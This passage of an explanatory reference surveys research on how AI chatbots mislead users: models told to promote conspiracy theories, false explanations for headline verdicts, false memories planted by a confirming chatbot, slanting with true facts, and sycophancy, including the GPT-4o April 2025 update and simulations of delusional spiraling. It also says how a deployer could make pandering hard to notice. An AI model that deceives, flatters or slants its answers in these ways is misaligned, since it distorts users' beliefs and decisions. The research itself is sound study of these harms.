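After the second rating, everyone whose chatbot had been told to promote the theory read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked to another chatbot, which was given the whole conversation and rebutted the first chatbot's false claims, and rated the theory a third time. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had reached 99 on the chemical-spraying theory ended at 10.

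Conditions for the correction were close to ideal. People were told within minutes that they had probably been misled, and the correction addressed the exact claims they had heard. Users of a slanted product would get no such correction unless somebody discovered the slant. Because ethics required the researchers to correct everyone immediately, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

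Falling below the starting point is also a lenient standard, because people started out giving a false theory about even odds of being true. The group that heard only the case against the theory is a better comparison. It ended 12.1 points below its starting point in Study 1 and 12.9 in Study 2. People who were misled and then corrected finished roughly 6 points higher than that group in Study 1 and 10 points higher in Study 2. Some of the false belief may have survived the correction. The correction may also have been a weaker argument, since it addressed particular claims and not the theory as a whole.

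### Public posts changed much less

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Nobody posted anything. The researchers counted participants as willing to post if their rating was above 50 out of 100.

After people heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The misleading conversations had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini made no clear difference. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the case against a theory changed willingness to post about three times as much as the case for it.

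Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, the result is reassuring about the spread of false beliefs but less reassuring about private decisions, because someone who wrongly believes a supplement is safe can take it without telling anyone.

### False explanations for a true-or-false verdict

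An AI can also mislead people without a conversation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then declared each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

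One false headline said Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The false explanation described a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign and named Raleigh as one of the stops. Details like these make a claim sound as if somebody has checked it.

By the study's estimates, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A false explanation added 0.32 points to the increase and 0.72 to the decrease. The scale spans four points, so 0.32 is equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The explanations clearly added to the effect, but the word "true" or "false" alone accounted for most of it.

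False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotive. A simpler reason may be that someone who has already rated a headline about right has much more room to move away from the truth than towards it. In Costello and colleagues' first two studies, where everyone began near the middle of the scale, truth and falsehood were about equally persuasive.

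People noticed some bad reasoning. An explanation that did not logically support its verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than one that did, although there was no clear difference for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false explanation.

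An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also describes a test that used trivia instead of headlines. That test mislabels at least one item, treating "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The figures above come only from the headlines.

### False memories that lasted a week

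Neither Costello's nor Danry's team checked what people believed after the session ended. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, retested people a week later, though they studied memories of an event rather than opinions. Their 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers parked their car, but the robbers had come on foot.

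The three groups answered the same questions, one in a written survey, one with a chatbot that followed a script, and one with a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with the participant and reinforce the answer. If someone said there had been a camera, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

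| Group | False memories on the day, out of 5 | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The 1.82 false memories amount to 36.4% of the five planted details. This is an average across participants, not the share of people who were misled. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, which suggests that asking the questions in a chat made little difference by itself. Confirming the answers added about half a false memory per person compared with the scripted chatbot, but the size of that effect is uncertain because each group had only about 50 people.

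A week later, people who had used the confirming chatbot had as many false memories as on the first day, and they were still more confident in their false memories than the group that had seen no misleading questions. But that group had begun to misremember more, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about a third, from 1.28 false memories to 0.82.

### A friendlier way of giving false advice

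A chatbot's manner can affect how much people trust it even when its claims stay the same. Liao and Sundar studied this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 adults and an AI health assistant that gave false information. The assistant claimed, for example, that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University's report on the study).

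Some participants saw a more conversational version of the assistant. According to the Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), this version added greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its answers letter by letter. Participants were less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of human judgement, which Liao and Sundar found was associated with greater trust.

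The experiment measured trust, not changes in belief, so its results can't be compared with the belief shifts in the other studies. And since the assistant misinformed every participant, the experiment doesn't show that a conversational style increases trust in false advice more than in good advice, though a deployer could use the style for either.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. Some saw only a small warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, some could choose whether to check, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, and when checking was optional, about half the people did not check.

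## Can an AI mislead with true statements alone?

An AI can leave a user with a false belief using only true statements. The conspiracy experiments are only weak evidence of this. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.55 points when told to be accurate, but it also made some false claims. A cleaner test keeps the facts the same and changes only how the AI presents them.

### Four ways to slant true statements

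Suppose a trial found that people who took a sleep supplement fell asleep 20 minutes sooner than people who took a dummy pill. The next morning, 10 in 100 people on the supplement felt groggy, compared with 4 in 100 on the dummy pill. A common prescription drug makes 20 in 100 groggy. An assistant that earns commission on the supplement could slant its answer in four ways without saying anything false.

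| Form | What the assistant might write | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "In a trial, people fell asleep 20 minutes sooner." | The user never learns about the grogginess. |
| Order and emphasis | Three paragraphs on falling asleep faster, then a last line noting that some people felt groggy | The user may stop reading, or take the last line for a minor point. |
| Wording | "Nine in ten people wake up without grogginess." | The figure is the same as "one in ten wakes up groggy", but sounds reassuring. |
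| Comparison | "It causes half as much grogginess as a common prescription drug." | The user was choosing between the supplement and nothing. |

A rival seller could use the same trial to claim, also truthfully, that the supplement more than doubles the risk of grogginess. Shi and colleagues add other variants, such as accurate quotations taken out of context. An AI system can also omit whole subjects, as in political censorship.

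### What models do when given a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested which of these methods models use when a deployer gives them a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. Each of its 160 scenarios, such as a family choosing a health plan, included three facts in favour of an option and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once with a system prompt requesting a neutral summary and once with a system prompt giving them a role, such as enrolment specialist, and an employer's goal, such as enrolling more families.

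The models included almost all of the unfavourable facts, 98.5% when they had a goal and 99.6% when they did not. The order changed more. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often when the models had a goal. The wording also shifted in favour of the goal for all twelve configurations. One summary described a yearly limit of $8,900 on the family's costs as "just $8,900" and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". But that summary also included an invented claim about low premiums.

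Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They picked out the goal-driven summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements on the pairs that the benchmark scored as most distorted, and in 14% on the least distorted pairs. Both people had all six facts in front of them, so the result doesn't show how far the summaries would move an ordinary user's beliefs. Six facts also fit easily into a summary. A model summarising hundreds would have to leave most of them out, so it would have much more room to mislead by omission.

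### How selected facts add up

The following calculation, which is this reference's own and not a published result, shows how far omission alone could shift a user's beliefs. Suppose a supplement is unsafe, but its seller wants users to believe it is safe. Two independent facts emerge each day. Each has a 3/5 chance of suggesting that the supplement is unsafe and a 2/5 chance of suggesting that it is safe. If the supplement were safe, these chances would be reversed. The AI reports one of the two facts each day, and always picks one that suggests the supplement is safe if it can.

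1. Both facts favour the truth on 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of days. On the other 64%, the AI has a fact for the falsehood to report.
2. A user who thinks the choice is random reasons that a fact for the falsehood is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood holds. The user therefore multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 1.5 after each such report, and divides them by 1.5 after each report for the truth.
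3. In a typical 25 days, the user hears 16 facts for the falsehood and 9 for the truth. Nine of the multiplications cancel out and seven remain. Starting from even odds, the user reaches 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 to 1, or 94% confidence in the falsehood.
4. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3 net multiplications. The user gains 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 of one per day on average, so the typical user passes 99% after about 40 days.

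If the AI had chosen facts at random, the same user would have become 99% confident in the truth after about 57 days. With selected facts, the user becomes that confident in the opposite conclusion, and does so sooner. The arithmetic is the same for a chatbot that picks facts to please the user, except that the conclusion then depends on what the user wants to hear.

A user who knows the exact selection rule gives less weight to a fact for the falsehood, because the AI could have found one on 64% of days even if the truth holds. If the falsehood holds, it could have found one on 84% of days (1 − 2/5 × 2/5), so such a report multiplies the odds of the falsehood by only 0.84 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.31. The user gives more weight to a fact for the truth, because the AI reports one only when it has nothing else. That happens on 36% of days if the truth holds and on 16% if the falsehood does, so the user divides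 the odds of the falsehood by 2.25.

Over the same 25 days, the informed user's odds on the truth rise to 2.25⁹ ÷ 1.3125¹⁶ ≈ 19 to 1. After reading identical reports, one user is 94% sure of the falsehood and the other is 95% sure of the truth. The informed user passes 99% after about 39 days, sooner than they would with randomly chosen facts. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove more generally that an alert reader can learn either more or less from selected evidence than from random evidence, depending on how the data vary.

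### What disclosure would have to reveal

Disclosure can thus undo the distortion completely in principle, but only if it is specific. A user who reads that "answers may favour our partners" would learn which way the AI leans, but not how many facts it had to choose from. Suppose the AI picks from five facts a day and the user, who otherwise knows the rule, thinks it picks from two. With five facts, the AI can find one that supports the falsehood on 92% of days. The user corrects too little for the selection and passes 99% confidence in the falsehood after about 25 days.

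*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. It shows that readers learn less when they can't verify whether the sender left data out or how much data the sender had, although evidence that clearly distinguishes between the possibilities makes up for some of the loss. A useful disclosure would therefore have to state the sender's goal, how the sender selected the data and how much data there was to choose from, and someone would have to be able to check it.

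People would also have to make the correction, and few will do so by calculating odds. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model, some participants played researchers, who could select a sample to win the approval of others playing evaluators. The evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

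A second source with the opposite interest may work better, because it requires less of the user. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models a jury that naively treats selected evidence as random. When both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, but someone who asks a single chatbot hears only one side.

### History summaries that shifted political opinions

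In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested framing on readers. They asked 1,912 people, sampled to resemble the US population, to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Each person read one of four versions, chosen at random: Wikipedia's, a default summary by GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o summary with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. The AI summaries were factually accurate.

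Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table shows Cohen's *d*, which is each difference divided by the spread of opinions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size |
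|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The two deliberate framings left readers about 0.3 points apart, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing clearly moved only conservatives. The default summary's effect was too small to detect reliably within any one of these groups.

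The experiment is good evidence that framing can steer opinions, but it can't show distortion, because a balanced account doesn't determine how someone should feel about strikes. Readers of GPT-4o's default account ended up with more left-leaning opinions than readers of Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, so either text could be the slanted one.

The events were also obscure. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), Karell said that summaries of a famous event, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have had no effect. He called the effects modest and said it is unknown whether they accumulate over many uses. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) fits his comment about famous events. In that experiment, slanted AI search results strongly shifted attitudes to ranked-choice voting,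 in which voters rank the candidates, but had less effect on people who already knew about it.

### Review summaries that raised willingness to buy

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries that AI models wrote without any instruction to slant them. On average across the models tested, 26% of summaries changed the overall sentiment of the source, for example from positive to neutral. In a second part of the study, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, and in 52% after reading the original.

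The paper describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes people about 60% more likely to say yes. The result doesn't apply to review summaries in general, because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that only 1.4% to 2.2% of product summaries turned a negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would have made the product less attractive. A summary that reverses a review's verdict may also contain errors, in which case the experiment did not test true statements alone.

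Commercial AI summaries may be more positive than the reviews they summarize. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with the underlying reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was larger for hotels with low ratings. The scoring tool relies on positive and negative words, so a fair summary could still score highly if it packed several praised features into a few sentences.

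A field experiment on a car-shopping site in Asia isolated the effect of omission more cleanly and measured real purchases. For *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to groups of about 22,000. Some groups saw a review summary listing a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others saw only the strengths. When the summary had no label, leaving out the weaknesses raised requests to consult a dealer from 1,752 to 1,934. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, a difference that chance could explain.

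Other groups saw the same two kinds of summary with the label "AI-Generated". Shoppers who saw the labelled summary with weaknesses bought 38 cars, and those who saw the labelled summary without them bought 87. The label reduced purchases only when the summary included weaknesses, and it didn't show shoppers what the one-sided summary had left out. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took weaknesses more seriously when they thought an AI had found them across many reviews.

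### Why checking each claim is not enough

A fact-checker who examined the 25 reports in the calculation would find them all true. To detect the slant, the fact-checker would have to compare them with all 50 available facts, because 16 of the 25 reports favour the falsehood but only about 20 of the 50 facts do. An auditor who sees only the AI's answers can't make that comparison.

A claim can follow soundly from the evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts this as a limit of these methods. Breaking a text into separate claims, a common first step in automated checking, can preserve the truth of each claim but lose what they imply together. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which studies news previews that mislead by omission, notes that most research in the area tests only whether content is correct.

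Some human fact-checkers penalise omission. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rates statements "half true" if they leave out important details or take things out of context, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). This works when a single statement has one glaring gap, but less well when the order or wording is misleading. A checklist of required facts would do little better there, since the models in Giannouris and colleagues' study scored almost perfectly on coverage and still slanted their summaries.

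### What "balance" means when the evidence is lopsided

Giving both sides equal space, the simplest form of balance, can also mislead. In the calculation, an AI that reported equal numbers of facts for the truth and the falsehood would leave a trusting user at even odds no matter how many it reported, even though three-fifths of the facts support the truth. Reporting facts in proportion to their numbers solves that problem only if they all carry the same weight. For example, one large trial that finds liver damage should count for more than testimonials from a dozen satisfied customers.

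Measures of balance have the same problem. Giannouris and colleagues compare the share of favourable facts that a summary includes with the share of unfavourable ones, which is reasonable when there are three of each. But suppose a supplement has nine small benefits and one serious risk. A short summary that mentions the risk and three of the benefits would include 100% of the unfavourable facts and 33% of the favourable ones, so it would score as slanted against the supplement. The researchers partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's summary with a neutral summary from the same model, but this comparison would not detect a slant already present in the neutral summary.

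Alessa and colleagues counted a summary as biased if it resembled the beginning of the source much more than the middle, because they considered every part of a review or interview relevant. The area chair who oversaw the paper's peer review objected that if all parts of an interview were equally valid, there would be no point in summarising it. Any summary has to rank facts by importance, which depends on the decision the reader faces. An answer to a lorry driver should mention morning grogginess first, but an answer to someone who is retired and sleeps late could perhaps leave it until last.

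## How can agreeing with users distort what they believe?

A chatbot can distort beliefs even if nobody has decided what people should believe. If it tends to agree with users, someone who suspects that a supplement is dangerous and someone who suspects that it is harmless can both end up more confident than the evidence justifies. This tendency, called sycophancy, usually starts as a side effect of training, but a company can also use it deliberately.

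### How training produces agreement

Human ratings can train a reward model to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with such claims over answers that correct them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training the chatbot on those scores makes it agree more often.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculated how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the probability of each answer. In their idealised account, training multiplies each probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the developer optimises for reward. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

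Suppose the model agrees with the remark about antibiotics 20% of the time before this training, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. With *β* = 1, the odds of agreement rise about 2.7 times and the rate reaches 40%. With *β* = 2, the odds rise 7.4 times and the rate reaches 65%. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. But a model that agreed only once in 1,000 answers before training would still agree less than 1% of the time, even with *β* = 2, so a model that already corrects the error reliably is partly protected.

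Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user who is wrong. They took prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring reply from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

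In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human ratings were causing sycophancy, as researchers already suspected. They found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they examined, which are now several generations old. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. In 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%.

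Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more reasonable than this history implies. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. In the collection that Sharma's team had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a collection with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%). The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

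There were exceptions. When users made mistaken moral claims on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was justified. They did not train a model on the ratings, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy such a weak preference would produce.

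### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increases it in general.

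OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the numbers were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

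By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

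By this account, the slant was unintended, and OpenAI removed it within days. A company that saw the same numbers and cared only about them would have had no reason to remove it.

### A simulated user and a pandering chatbot

One agreeable answer may do little harm. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked what happens over a long conversation. Their study is a computer simulation in which no people took part. The simulated user is trying to work out which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" or "vaccines are dangerous", and starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

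1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The bot makes one claim. At a rate that the researchers set, it panders, which means making whatever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
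4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial. Each claim multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5.

The bot has no view of its own to promote. But if the user happens to voice the falsehood first, one pandering reply raises their confidence in it from 50% to 60%. This makes them more likely to voice it again, and two more replies agreeing with it raise their confidence to 69% and then 77%. Once replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those supporting the truth by 12, the user is more than 99% sure of the falsehood.

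Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of pandering, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and counted those in which the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It was significantly more common at a pandering rate of 10%, and it kept rising with the rate, reaching half of the conversations when the bot always pandered. Such a bot's replies contain no information about the truth, so users become certain of whichever side they happened to lean towards early on.

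False claims alone do not explain the result. A bot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every rate.

The researchers argue that if a perfect reasoner can be misled in this way, it should be no surprise that real people can be too. However, the simulated user hears only from the bot, while a real user can ask a doctor or close the app. Records of real conversations still fit a feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chats in which users had expressed delusions, such as that the chatbot was sentient. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other explained these chats better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

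### Why truthful replies and informed users are not enough

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies in the simulation. One was to stop the bot from inventing anything, so it could pander only by choosing among true facts. This made false certainty less common, but the rate still rose as the bot pandered more.

The model's settings explain both results. As in the earlier calculation with two facts a day, a truthful bot can find support for the falsehood in 64% of rounds and for the truth in 84%, so it can support users more often when they are right. But once a run of bad luck has made a user more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the replies they receive will support it. If a truthful bot always panders, the rate of false certainty is about 15%, according to a direct calculation from these settings (not a figure from the paper). The rate is half when the bot can invent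 claims, and under 1% when it is impartial.

The other remedy was to tell users that the bot might pander. An informed user estimates from the bot's replies both how often it panders and which statement is true. The warning made false certainty much rarer, but when the pandering rate was between 10% and 50%, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, because users have good reason to keep listening to a bot that is often honest. Above that range, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the bot, so they learned little about the question but were not misled.

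When the remedies were combined, a pandering bot restricted to true facts did more damage to informed users than one that could make things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as pandering. A company that wanted its chatbot to pander unnoticed would therefore have a reason to keep it truthful.

Real people may benefit from a warning even less than the simulated ones. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who didn't, and considered it less objective. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and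 no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but they show that people can lower their opinion of a source without discounting its advice to the same degree.

### What happens to real people

The conflict experiment builds on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

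The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those with the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, did not affect these judgements, and neither did whether people thought a human had written it.

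Participants also rated the supportive replies as higher in quality and placed more trust in the sycophantic chatbot that wrote them. Their stated willingness to use that chatbot again was 13% higher, and many described it as objective or fair.

These experiments had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their conduct rather than support raising it. No one can say who was at fault in the 800 private conflicts, so the live experiment shows more clearly that the replies influenced people's beliefs than that they distorted them. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives at least a rough standard, and the supportive replies moved people away from it.

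A puzzle with a known answer avoids this problem. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot gave them further examples. Many people in such tasks guess a narrower rule, such as "each number is two more than the last", and an example like 8-10-12 seems to confirm it. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was not told how to choose examples, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random-examples group than any other, which may account for some of the difference.

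*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. The one-sided selection of facts made attitudes more extreme, whereas validation made the conversations enjoyable. Removing the validation would therefore do little to make a chatbot less misleading.

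The most important counterevidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people were given tasks such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then made a decision either after talking to an AI or without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82% expected the AI to drive people apart.

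A version of the AI told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no AI. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from what an agreeable adviser tells them but allow for the usual amount of flattery, so only an unusual amount misleads them.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's and Rathje's teams mainly compared agreement with disagreement, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreement with no advice. Even a biased adviser can be better than none if it has information the user lacks, which is more likely with an investment problem than with a quarrel the chatbot has been told only one side of. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje's team found effects on political attitudes only from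 models made more sycophantic or more disagreeable than usual, not from standard models.

Evidence on confidence is mixed too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident after discussing opinions with a chatbot, but the increase was about the same however sycophantic the chatbot was. They rated the most objective version as less respectful than the others.

Few experiments last long enough to show whether people come to depend on an agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which ran for three weeks. Sycophantic AI made people feel understood in the way they associate with close friends and family, and made those relationships seem like harder work by comparison. This could also affect what people believe, because friends and family are often the ones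 who tell them they are wrong.

### ChatGPT and Grok with users of different politics

A chatbot can adjust to a user's views without being told what they are. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, using language models that played users with different politics. These simulated users talked about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety but never stated their ideology.

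In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial viewpoint. They expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on who seemed to be asking. The effect appeared early in a conversation and was strongest for users with extreme views. Sometimes the chatbots went on to encourage real-world political action.

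This form of paired-prompt test is revealing because the strength of the evidence on vaccine safety doesn't depend on the politics of the person asking. But a language model played the users, so no real person's beliefs were affected, and simulated users may signal their politics more plainly than people do.

### How a side effect becomes a tool

A company that wants its chatbot to agree with users doesn't have to train it explicitly for agreement. OpenAI's account suggests that giving more weight to users' approval can be enough. Training the chatbot to keep users coming back could have a similar effect, since people in Cheng's experiments said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that took their side. The company's records would then refer only to satisfaction or engagement, not to beliefs.

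The criteria used to grade answers can also hide the aim. Developers often have a second language model score answers during training. To test how much its instructions matter, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading criteria that emphasised one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. Nobody had asked for sycophancy, but some criteria rewarded validating the user's views. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasised the value and in 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

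A deployer can also make a model sycophantic without retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues did this to GPT-4o with a system prompt alone. Even without such an instruction, information about the user can make a model more sycophantic. In another of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, placing a short profile of a fictional user before that user's message raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

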